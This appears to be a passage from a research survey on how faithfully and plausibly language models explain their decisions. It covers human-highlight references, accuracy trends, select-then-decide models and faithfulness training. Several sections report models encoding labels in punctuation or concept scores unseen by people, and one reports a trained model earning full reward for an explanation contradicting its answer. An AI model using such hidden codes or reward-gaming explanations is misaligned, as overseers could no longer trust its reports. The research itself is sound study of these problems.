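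The usual remedy is to keep only the words that most annotators chose, but this can hide a real difference of opinion. For one post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and highlighted words about immigration and politics. The third chose "offensive" and was the only one to highlight "idiot", which is a good reason for that label, but a majority vote removes both. Muscato and colleagues therefore also train and score models with graded references, in which a word counts for more if more people highlighted it. Even when explanations are scored against the majority's words, models with similar accuracy can have very different scores. Two of their English models had accuracies of 69.8% and 69.6% but token F1 scores of 0.411 and 0.651.

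### Phonemes and spoken commands

Speech offers a reference that depends less on opinion, because a sound occurs at a definite time. In the TIMIT recordings, linguists marked where each phoneme, or basic speech sound, begins and ends. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used these marks to test explanations of a phoneme recogniser. For one sentence read by all 630 speakers, they silenced random pieces of each recording and used LIME to estimate how much each piece contributed to a given phoneme in the output.

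Ordinary LIME ranked the correct piece among its top three 62% of the time. Wu and colleagues then limited each round of silencing to a short stretch of the recording, since distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme, and cut the audio into equal 70-millisecond pieces. The rate rose to 96%, compared with 12% for a random ranking.

This result is far better than BERT's 0.315 on ATIS, but the scoring is also far more lenient. An explanation succeeds if the right piece is in its top three, regardless of the other two. If the reference is a single piece, a successful explanation with three highlights has a token F1 of 0.5. The equal pieces also made success easier, because about 40% of the linguists' segments overlapped more than one piece and finding any of them counted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raised the score.

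The gap between 96% and 12% is still good evidence that the method usually finds the right part of the recording. The reference suits the task because a recogniser has to get most of its information from the sound itself. It would be a poor reference for a phoneme that the recogniser had predicted from neighbouring phonemes, which is possible because the recogniser also uses their usual order. A system that recognises whole words has more scope to do this. *Listening with Attention* (2026) reports that speech recognition still has no widely adopted way to produce explanations that are faithful and precisely timed for each word.

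For spoken commands, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, scored each word by silencing it in the recording. Their example is "Turn up the bedroom heat", which a model correctly labelled with the action "increase", the object "heat" and the location "bedroom". The results for silencing one word at a time were:

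| Label | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Each label has its own explanation, so each needs its own list of reference words. The most important word for each label is the one a person would expect. But "the" contributed slightly more to "increase" than "turn" did, and an explanation that showed this would score lower if the reference words were "turn" and "up".

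Pastor and colleagues had no reference words, so they asked 35 people with some knowledge of machine learning to rate explanations on a four-point scale. The average was 3.13 for English commands and 3.37 for Italian ones, and everyone preferred the explanations to random scores. Ratings don't require a single correct list of words, so a rater can still approve of an explanation that includes an irrelevant word such as "the". But they measure plausibility, and the raters were recruited from nearby universities and laboratories. To test faithfulness separately, the researchers silenced the highest-scoring words, which lowered the model's confidence about twice as much as silencing random ones.

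### Sentiment and forced labour

Brandl and Eberle asked four language models to classify film reviews in English, Danish and Italian as positive or negative, and to decide whether news articles contained particular signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to list the words that supported its answer. They compared these lists with attributions they computed for the same models using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input words.

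On the English reviews, the self-explanations of three models agreed moderately with human highlights, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.60. The fourth model, Mixtral, scored 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was usually lower in Danish and Italian, though Llama 3 reached 0.54 to 0.59. The computed attributions had kappas near zero in most cases, so they agreed with the human highlights hardly more than by chance.

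Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the highlighted words and measuring the model's confidence in its answer. The self-explanations agreed more closely with people, but neither kind of explanation was consistently more faithful, and the human highlights did about as well as both. Sun compared three types of highlights and found a similar gap between human agreement and faithfulness. Highlights based on interactions between passages did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

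The near-zero kappas may make the attributions look stranger than they were. Brandl and Eberle found that the most influential words were often in the instructions to the model, not in the review or article. Human annotators had highlighted words only in the review or article, so a fair comparison had to leave the instructions out. The instructions' influence also weakens the test of faithfulness, because masking words in the text had limited effect on the models' confidence.

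Brandl and Eberle helped the self-explanations by telling the models how many words to choose, based on the number in the human reference. They did this because models without a limit listed about 80% of the words in a review, while people had highlighted about 30%. The reviews are also well known, so the models may have seen them, or even the human highlights, during training.

Agreement was lower for forced labour and varied by sign. The self-explanations had kappas of 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, and 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability, which has fewer telltale words. A low score here could come from the model or from the difficulty of deciding which words in a long article show that someone is vulnerable.

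### Legal experts and court cases

Expert judgment can serve as a gold standard for explanations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They extracted rationales with two techniques. MaRC searches for a set of passages that is sufficient, comprehensive and short. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the rationale with the greatest effect on the prediction.

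The disagreement in the title is between experts and the techniques. One legal expert selected passages from ten cases that supported a finding of a violation. A second expert then read only the passages selected by the first expert and by both techniques, and judged whether they supported a violation and were sufficient to establish one. The second expert found that ISR's rationales neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one in nine of the ten cases, and found the same of MaRC's in seven.

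MaRC nevertheless did well in deletion tests. On scales corrected for empty inputs, where higher is better, it scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. MaRC's rationales therefore seem to have captured much of what affected the classifier, even though a lawyer usually found them inadequate.

Many of the rationales were fragments, such as "000 . 8 . on 28". ISR extracted 25 of them from one Russian housing case, and 14 contain a paragraph number, often with the start of a date. The classifier may have responded to the document's layout, which would be a troubling cue for a legal decision. But the researchers had told ISR to select unbroken runs of at least five tokens, and most of the fragments are about that long, so some may just result from having to choose short runs from a long text. A further test,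 which removed the highlighted words and retrained the classifier, ranked ISR above MaRC, so the automatic tests don't settle which explanation is correct.

The expert standard also has limits. It rests on ten cases and one person's judgement, because expert time is expensive. The first expert also knew that the court had found a violation and selected passages to support that outcome, whereas the classifier had to predict it. Four legal experts needed twelve pilot cases to agree on the criteria, including when a passage "supports" a conclusion. They labelled the cases independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines.

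## Whether explanations improve as accuracy rises

The idea that explanations improve with accuracy can mean three things, any of which could be true without the others. It can mean that more accurate models explain their decisions better than less accurate ones, that a single model explains its correct answers better than its mistakes, or that raising a model's accuracy through training also improves its explanations.

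Researchers have tested all three, but with different kinds of explanation, and some studies measure faithfulness while others measure plausibility. Many compare small models with large ones, which are usually but not always more accurate.

### Comparing more and less accurate models

An early comparison found no clear relationship. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested eight models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used sentence pairs that people had written to fool a model. The writers also explained why each label was correct and why the model might have got it wrong.

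For 60 of these pairs, three of the researchers marked the words that each writer seemed to consider important. They then correlated the marks with the words' integrated gradients scores. To allow for coincidence, they subtracted the correlation they got with an explanation written for a different pair.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 35.8% | 0.04 |
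| LSTM network | 40.0% | 0.29 |
| BERT, smaller version | 48.0% | 0.39 |
| BERT, larger version | 49.2% | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 50.5% | 0.31 |
| ELECTRA, smaller version | 52.3% | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 55.4% | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, larger version | 58.1% | 0.20 |

Across all eight models, agreement with people correlated with accuracy at 0.42, but this came entirely from the bag-of-words model, which scored low on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. The larger version of each language model was more accurate than the smaller one but agreed less with people.

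This result is about plausibility, since it compares attributions with human reasons. It covers only pairs that the models got wrong, because the writers gave explanations only when they had fooled a model. Even the best model was right only 58% of the time, so the study can't show what happens when accuracy is high.

In later research, Siegel and colleagues tested whether the self-explanations of 75 models mention inserted words that change a decision, using the phi-CCT and related measures. The models came from 13 families and ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy, and larger models scored higher within each family.

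The association was strongest for the area under the curve, which covers explanations of several lengths, so length is unlikely to account for the trend. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the influential words than smaller models when both mentioned irrelevant words at the same rate.

Accuracy is an imprecise measure of skill at the bottom of this range, though. Siegel and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't fit the requested format, so some of the smallest models did worse than guessing. A model that can't follow a simple formatting instruction probably can't write an informative explanation either. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the ability to follow instructions rather than skill at the task.

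Siegel and colleagues also question why the accurate models did well. They tested 34 models in two versions, one trained to follow instructions and one that only continued text and so imitated the human explanations in its prompt. Neither version was consistently more faithful. The text-continuing versions scored higher on sentence pairs, and the instruction-trained versions did so on multiple-choice questions. Much of the difference seemed to come from how long the explanations were.

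If models do about as well by imitating people as by explaining themselves, accurate models may seem faithful only because the human way of doing these tasks is also the most accurate. This is the convergence reply again, and under it the explanations could still be right by coincidence. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing tasks that have several plausible ways to reach the answer.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied a different kind of explanation. A model labels a film review, makes the smallest edit it expects to reverse its own label, and then labels the edited review. For example, it might replace "dull" and "predictable" with "engaging" and "enjoyable". If the label changes from negative to positive, the explanation counts as faithful.

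Across ten Llama and Qwen models tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, the rank correlation between a model's size and its success rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, most of the gain came among the smaller models. With the basic prompt, Llama's success rate was 3% at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. On sentence pairs, it kept rising, from 65% at 8 billion to 87% at 70 billion.

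These figures relate faithfulness to size, and Kalyvas and colleagues don't report how accurately the models labelled the original texts. Their test may also measure skill at writing and classification rather than self-knowledge. A large model could rewrite a bad review as a good one and then label it as good without using any information specific to how it makes decisions. Having each model label another model's edits would help to settle this.

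Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between size and this measure of plausibility. Asking a model to list the important words before editing produced the closest match with human marks in 15 of 20 comparisons, but the most faithful edits usually came from a prompt that just kept the original question and answer in the conversation.

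Simulatability doesn't rise steadily with model size either, since the largest gain Mayne and colleagues found came from a model with 4 billion parameters that did little better than guessing.

### Comparing a model's right and wrong answers

A comparison between one model's correct answers and its mistakes holds its size and training constant. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, made this comparison by checking explanations against the model's internal activity. One of their tasks requires linking two facts. To say which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, a model can first work out that Ingmar Bergman directed it and then recall that Bergman was Swedish. The test has four steps:

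1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second language model finds the linking item in the explanation, such as "Ingmar Bergman".
3. The researchers record the first model's internal activity at the point where it has just read "Persona", and use a method called Patchscopes to translate that activity into words.
4. If the translation includes the linking item, the explanation counts as faithful.

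For classifying news articles and legal documents, they instead list the concepts that an explanation cites. They remove each concept's trace from the model's internal activity and check whether this affects the model's confidence in its label. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts that matter. The table gives the average scores for right and wrong answers:

| Model | Linked facts: right / wrong | News: right / wrong | Legal documents: right / wrong |
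|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% / 57.6% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% / 55.0% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% / 60.2% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% / 32.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

Explanations of right answers scored higher than explanations of wrong ones in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the average difference across all twelve was about 6 percentage points. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A fair coin would land heads at least nine times in twelve about 7% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and datasets. Some comparisons also have uneven numbers of right and wrong answers. For example, Gemma 2 2B got only 7% of the linked-fact questions right.

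Another weakness of the linked-facts test is that finding Bergman in the internal activity shows only that the model had the name available, not that it used the name to reach "Sweden". Even when the models answered correctly, the researchers found the true linking item only 48% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the method may have missed it, or the models may have gone straight from the film to the country. If they went straight to the country, an explanation that cited Bergman would misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even though it was correct about the film.

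Teofili and colleagues found that the gap in explanation faithfulness between right and wrong answers depends heavily on the model. In their record-matching task, they deleted the parts of the records that a model had scored as most important and tracked how quickly F1 fell. The faithfulness score is the area under the F1 curve, and a smaller area means a more faithful explanation.

With a basic prompt, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's explanations scored 0.47 lower for correct decisions than for wrong ones. That gap is large, given that average scores for self-explanations ranged from about 0.13 to 0.32. For GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.05 at most. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced Claude's gap to 0.09, so its size depended on the prompt.

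Claude's large gap is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the correct label. This score, like F-Fidelity's, can therefore give a faithful explanation of an error a low mark. CERTA, an external method that swaps in values from other records, showed almost no gap, so the scoring may not be the cause. But when the models instead explained themselves by editing the records to reverse their decisions, Claude's edits worked better for right answers than for wrong ones with two prompts, and worse with the third.

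The gap is much wider when people judge the explanations. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a person or a language model had written a text, and why. Three annotators then judged the explanations. For the three models with a full breakdown, the annotators accepted 65% of the explanations for the 387 correct decisions and 19% of the explanations for the 213 wrong ones.

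GPT-4o was more accurate on human texts than on machine texts, but the annotators rejected its reasons more often when it was right about human texts. It correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts and 64 of 100 machine texts. The annotators rejected its reasons for 47% of the correct decisions about human texts and 20% of those about machine texts, which amounts to more than a third of all its correct decisions.

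One model labeled a text as machine-written because of errors such as "The book were interesting", although people are more likely to make such mistakes. Explanations that cited features the text didn't have made up 2% of GPT-4o's rejected explanations when its label was right and 11% when the label was wrong. For a large Llama model, the figures were 6% and 19%.

The annotators judged whether the reasons were sound, but they could not tell whether the models had used them. For example, bad grammar is a poor reason to suspect that a machine wrote a text, but it may have been the model's actual reason. Sound reasons are also harder to give for false conclusions, so explanations of right answers would probably be rated as sounder even if the model's explanations were equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

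### Training a model to be more accurate

Training lets researchers follow the same model as its accuracy rises. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues did this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024). On sentence pairs with three possible labels, the models began at 31% to 38% accuracy, close to guessing. Ten passes through 5,000 labelled examples raised their accuracy considerably.

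The researchers compared two kinds of rationale with human highlights. For the self-explanation, they asked the model to list the most important words and told it how many words people had highlighted. For the attribution, they used a simpler relative of integrated gradients that needs only the gradient at the real input. The token F1 scores for sentence pairs were:

| Model | Self-explanation: before / after training | Attribution: before / after training |
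|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.49 |

Random words scored 0.27. Training brought the attributions closer to the human highlights in all three models but moved the self-explanations further away. The results for fact-checking were less uniform. Attributions agreed more with people as accuracy rose during training, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97. For self-explanations, the correlations were −0.36, −0.06 and 0.86.

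A likely reason is that an attribution is calculated from the model's output for a label, so it changes when training changes how the model decides. The self-explanation comes from a separate request, and training doesn't reward the model for keeping it consistent with how it decides. Before training, Llama 3's attributions and self-explanations were about equally close to the human highlights. Afterwards, their closeness to the highlights differed by 0.19, so they can't both reflect the change in how the model decides.

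Training on labels alone may also make a model worse at explaining in general. Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 texts to recognise machine writing. On texts from a Llama model, its F1 for labels rose by 0.2 percentage points, but its F1 for explanations fell by 3.2. On its own texts, its F1 fell by 4.3 points for labels and 6.5 for explanations. They suspect that the model overfitted the training texts and lost some of its general language skills. This result comes from one model and one training run, but it is consistent with the results for sentence pairs.

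### Models that repeat one label

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested whether the rationales were faithful. They masked the words in each rationale and measured how often the model changed its label, which is called the flip rate. Before training, Llama 2 labelled over 80% of the sentence pairs "entailment", meaning the second sentence follows from the first. Masking every word of the input changed none of Llama 2's or Mistral's labels. A model like this has a flip rate near zero for every rationale, good or bad.

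Training makes the model respond to its input, so the flip rate rises along with accuracy. This can easily look like an improvement in the explanations. Mistral's flip rates on sentence pairs show the problem:

| Words masked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3% | 27.0% |
| Self-explanation | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| Attribution | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Human highlights | 0.7% | 50.0% |
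| Every word | 0.0% | 68.7% |

The flip rate for self-explanations rose by 15 percentage points, but the rate for random words rose by 27. After training, masking the words Mistral named changed its label less often than masking random words. This may be partly because the model sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. The attribution clearly did better than random words after training, but the results from before training can't show whether it had become more faithful.

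Fayyaz and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about self-explanations, since some of the models in those studies could hardly do the tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues' smallest Llama model may have had the same problem. If it called nearly every film review positive, few edits could reverse its label.

The distortion is in the opposite direction when a model is already accurate. Before training, the models sorted short medical biographies by occupation with 83% to 90% accuracy. As accuracy rose further, the flip rates fell, from 19.3% to 8.9% for Mistral's self-explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned additional cues, so they could still decide correctly without a few of the words.

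That doesn't necessarily mean the explanations became less faithful, because the flip rate for random words also fell by about half, from 5.5% to 2.7%. The words Mistral named still had more than three times as much effect as random ones. These ratios are rough because they come from only about a hundred biographies, but they give a fairer comparison than the flip rates alone.

### Asking for richer explanations

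Accuracy can also change when a model has to explain itself. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, showed four models a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify a new one. They varied what the model had to provide:

- the label alone
- a short written explanation
- a list of visual features
- if–then rules based on the examples
- statements in description logic, a formal language that a program can check

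Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% for the label alone to 90.1% for description logic. Most of the fall came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better with description logic than with no explanation. An ordinary written explanation lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

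Description logic, the richest format, didn't produce the best explanations either. Another language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Description logic scored 2.31 for covering the important things in the picture, while the other formats scored 3.62 to 3.70. The researchers suspect that the models lack training in this kind of formal writing. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it shows how a demanding request can affect accuracy, but not how training for accuracy affects explanations.

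### Difficulty, length and choice of measure

The picture experiment also shows how the difficulty of a test can link accuracy to explanation quality. The models were the same throughout, but when the number of possible classes rose from two to four, accuracy fell, and the rating for naming features that set the chosen class apart from the others fell from 3.86 to 3.40. Showing five labelled pictures of each class instead of one raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and this rating by 0.26.

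Difficulty is a particular problem when comparing right and wrong answers, because models tend to make mistakes on harder cases. Teofili and colleagues suggest that a hard case may cause both the error and the incoherent explanation. None of these studies matched right and wrong answers by difficulty, as a fair comparison would. Comparisons between models avoid much of this problem because every model gets the same questions.

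Explanation length can also have a larger effect than training. When Fayyaz and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo how many words people had highlighted in each fact-checking example, its token F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.43, a larger change than any from training on sentence pairs. Length doesn't seriously weaken the earlier results, because Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison before and after training used the same target length, and Siegel and colleagues' area under the curve covers several lengths.

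Whether explanations improve as accuracy rises depends on how they are measured. Prasad and colleagues compared attributions with human reasons and found no relationship with accuracy, while Siegel and colleagues tested what self-explanations mentioned and found a clear one. These results are compatible because a model's explanations can become more faithful without its reasons becoming more like human ones.

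The relation between models has the best support of the three. Siegel and colleagues found the trend across dozens of models and three datasets, and it holds within model families and after allowing for length. Explanations of right answers are only slightly and inconsistently more faithful than explanations of wrong ones, and the evidence that training on labels improves self-explanations is weaker still. The evidence for the trend between models is limited to common-sense tasks and doesn't separate accuracy from size. Models of similar size often differ in accuracy, so comparing them could show which of the two matters.

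A trend across many models also does not reliably predict how any two of them compare. In Bhan and colleagues' news task, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B had almost the same accuracy, 88.7% and 88.9%. When they answered correctly, the smaller model's explanations scored 96% for faithfulness and the larger model's scored 74%.

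## Building and training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model on labels alone doesn't reliably improve its self-explanations and may make them worse. Researchers have tried two more direct methods. Some design the model so that it has to base its decision on its own explanation. Others train it to report what affected its decision by rewarding accurate reports.

The first method seems to prevent unfaithful explanations, because the part of the model that makes the decision receives only the explanation and can't rely on anything else.

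### What a select-then-decide model guarantees

In a select-then-decide model, the predictor receives only the words the selector passes on, so no other word can affect the label it predicts. This holds for every input by design, so it doesn't need to be tested.

The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which still reads the whole text, and the words it selects can be meaningless. In one beer review, people had highlighted a description of a murky, honey-coloured beer with a low head. A standard model of this kind selected only a full stop and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance.

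Liu and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked this case, but they also show how training can produce such a rationale even when the data contains no shortcut.

### How a full stop can come to mean "positive"

Suppose a training set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. Punctuation then reveals nothing about the label. The selector may pass on only one character, and early in training it happens to choose as follows:

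| | Full stop passed on | Comma passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Negative reviews (100) | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 full stops that reach the predictor, 60 come from positive reviews. The predictor can therefore get 60% of the labels right by answering "positive" to a full stop and "negative" to a comma. Training also adjusts the selector to improve the predictor's accuracy, so the selector passes on the full stop from more positive reviews and the comma from more negative ones. These changes reinforce each other until every positive review yields a full stop and accuracy reaches 100%.

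In the original data, P(positive | full stop) is 0.5. Among the selected characters, it rises to 0.6 and then to 1. The selector created this link between full stops and positive labels, so cleaning the original data would not have prevented it.

By the end of training, the selector classifies the review itself and passes on a punctuation mark that encodes the result, and the predictor only decodes the mark. Replacing "delicious" with "disgusting" might make the selector pass on a comma instead of a full stop and reverse the decision, although neither word would ever appear in a rationale. The rationale is therefore faithful to the predictor but not to the model as a whole.

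Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in real beer reviews. They had a selector pick about 10% of each review at random and trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. However, the first predictor did poorly on new reviews. It may have memorised its training fragments, whereas a code shared with the selector could also work on new text.

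### Attacking the code

Their remedy gives better evidence. It adds a third module, the attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker can easily exploit the punctuation code, because it can select a full stop from any negative review. It would have more difficulty if the predictor relied on real praise, because many negative reviews don't contain any.

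The researchers alternate between training the attacker and training the other two modules. They also train the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as noise by giving each label a probability of 0.5. If a pattern appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and a share P₂ of negative reviews, and the selector and attacker use it wherever they can, the predictor's best estimate of the probability of "positive" for that pattern is 1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂).

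Liu and colleagues derive this formula to show that the remedy does not rule out real praise. Even if praise were as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, the estimate would be 0.75, which is still "positive". But the full stop occurs in every review, so its estimate would also be 0.75. The remedy therefore still allows the code, but rewards it less than a phrase that occurs in every positive review and only 20% of negative ones, whose estimate would be 0.92.

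In practice this incentive seems to have been enough. The attacker often succeeded against standard models on the beer reviews, but only about half the time after the remedy, which is close to chance. The results for hotel reviews were:

| Topic | Accuracy: standard / with remedy | Token F1: standard / with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 97.5% / 97.5% | 0.471 / 0.517 |
| Service | 97.5% / 97.0% | 0.335 / 0.471 |
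| Cleanliness | 96.0% / 96.5% | 0.316 / 0.364 |

The standard models were nearly always right, but their rationales matched human highlights poorly. Length doesn't explain the poor match, because the models selected about as many words as people did. For service, the remedy raised token F1 by almost 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point, or one review in a test set of 200. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of such models.

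A low F1 is also more informative here than it was for BERT on ATIS, where the attribution method might have misidentified the words the model used. In a select-then-decide model, we know which words the predictor received, so a low F1 means that either the selector chose poor words or the human highlights missed good ones. The F1 of 0.471 for service after the remedy suggests that much of the problem remains, though the text experiments all used a single random seed.

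### Codes in written explanations and concept scores

A written explanation can carry far more coded information than a punctuation mark can. Kunz and colleagues trained two generators to explain answers to common-sense questions. One learned only to write explanations, while the other also learned to predict the label. Human judges found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first generator's explanations and 10.7% of the second's.

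The researchers then trained classifiers to answer the questions using these explanations. Accuracy was 33.8% without explanations, 46.0% with the first generator's and 46.8% with the second's, so the second generator's explanations were just as useful despite being worse. Kunz and colleagues suggest that invented details may add helpful context. The second generator's wording may also have contained clues to the label it had learned to predict, much as the full stop did.

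Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead of selected words. One part of the model scores each concept, and a second part decides from the scores alone. For the Boston to Denver question, the scores might be 0.97 for "mentions food", 0.95 for "mentions an airline" and 0.02 for "mentions a price". A user can read these scores, correct one that is wrong and see whether the decision changes.

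The second part receives only the scores, but a score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. If developers train both parts together for accuracy, the first part could learn to score "mentions an airline" at 0.95 when the intent is "meal" and at 0.99 when the intent is "airline". A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second part could base its whole decision on the difference.

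Developers can block this by rounding every score to 0 or 1, though accuracy may fall if the listed concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Combinations of rounded scores can still stand for labels if training only loosely requires each score to match its concept, and ten yes/no scores have 1,024 combinations. Developers can detect leakage by correcting wrong scores by hand. If the decisions get worse, the second part of the model was using the scores for something other than the named concepts.

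### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

The other method leaves the model's design alone and changes its training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the word-insertion test behind the phi-CCT into a reward. One of their illustrations is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report:

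1. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful.
2. The researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit.
3. The model explains its second answer.
4. The explanation earns 1 point if it mentions "secretly", because the word changed the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer had stayed the same, only an explanation that left the word out would have earned the point.

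The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates 16 explanations for each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Half of the insertions in the training data change the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only half the points.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on sentence pairs and questions about social situations. They used either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and trained a separate copy of each model for each kind. They then tested the copies on new questions from the same tasks and on two tasks that were not in the training data. The phi-CCT scores were:

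| Insertion | Model | Same tasks: before / after | New tasks: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 / 0.54 | −0.07 / 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.04 / 0.66 | 0.01 / 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.69 |

The gains on familiar tasks were large. If half of the insertions were influential, a model that mentioned 83% of those and 17% of the others would score 0.66. On new tasks, there was almost no gain for random words but a substantial one for opinions, especially with Qwen.

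In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, the correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 on familiar tasks. But the training evidently didn't teach the models to disclose these influences, since their explanations still tended to leave out the influential words.

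The reward also depends only on whether a word appears, not on whether the explanation makes sense. One question asked what Remy, who was giving directions in a hurry, would want to do next. Llama originally answered that Remy would want to give directions in an organised fashion. When the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it answered that Remy would want to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, it explained that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer but earned the full reward.

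Cheah and colleagues didn't measure the effect on task accuracy. They rewarded only the explanations, but the same parameters produce the decisions, so those could have changed too. This also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. Before training, the researchers determined which inserted words influenced the model's decisions, and they didn't update those results afterward, so some of the words may no longer affect the trained model.

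### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one task, a model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". A second model, the explainer, then has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right:

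| Model being explained | Trained copy of the same model | Trained copy of the other model | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training made a very large difference, and each model was better explained by its own copy. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that others lack. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the explainer is a retrained copy and the model it explains stays fixed.

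The hint task also allows a simpler strategy. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question itself. Llama can try the same thing, but its answer may differ from Qwen's. The copy therefore has an advantage even if it knows nothing about how Qwen reached its original decision.

Another of their tasks can't be solved this way. The explainer receives a pattern of internal activity from Llama 3.1 8B and describes the kind of text that produces it. A language model then scores the description for similarity to a reference description. As explainers, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70, but the older, closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77. The benefit therefore seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

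Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on a wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent search for odd responses in real conversations and edit the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

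The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and, separately, on data about each other. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The difference between the studies may come from the tasks, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question again more easily than it can work out how often it would make an odd mistake in 30 attempts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* still provides some evidence of an advantage outside multiple-choice hints. The small advantage it found for models' own explanations also held for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, so access to private reasoning can't be the whole cause.

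### Learning the test

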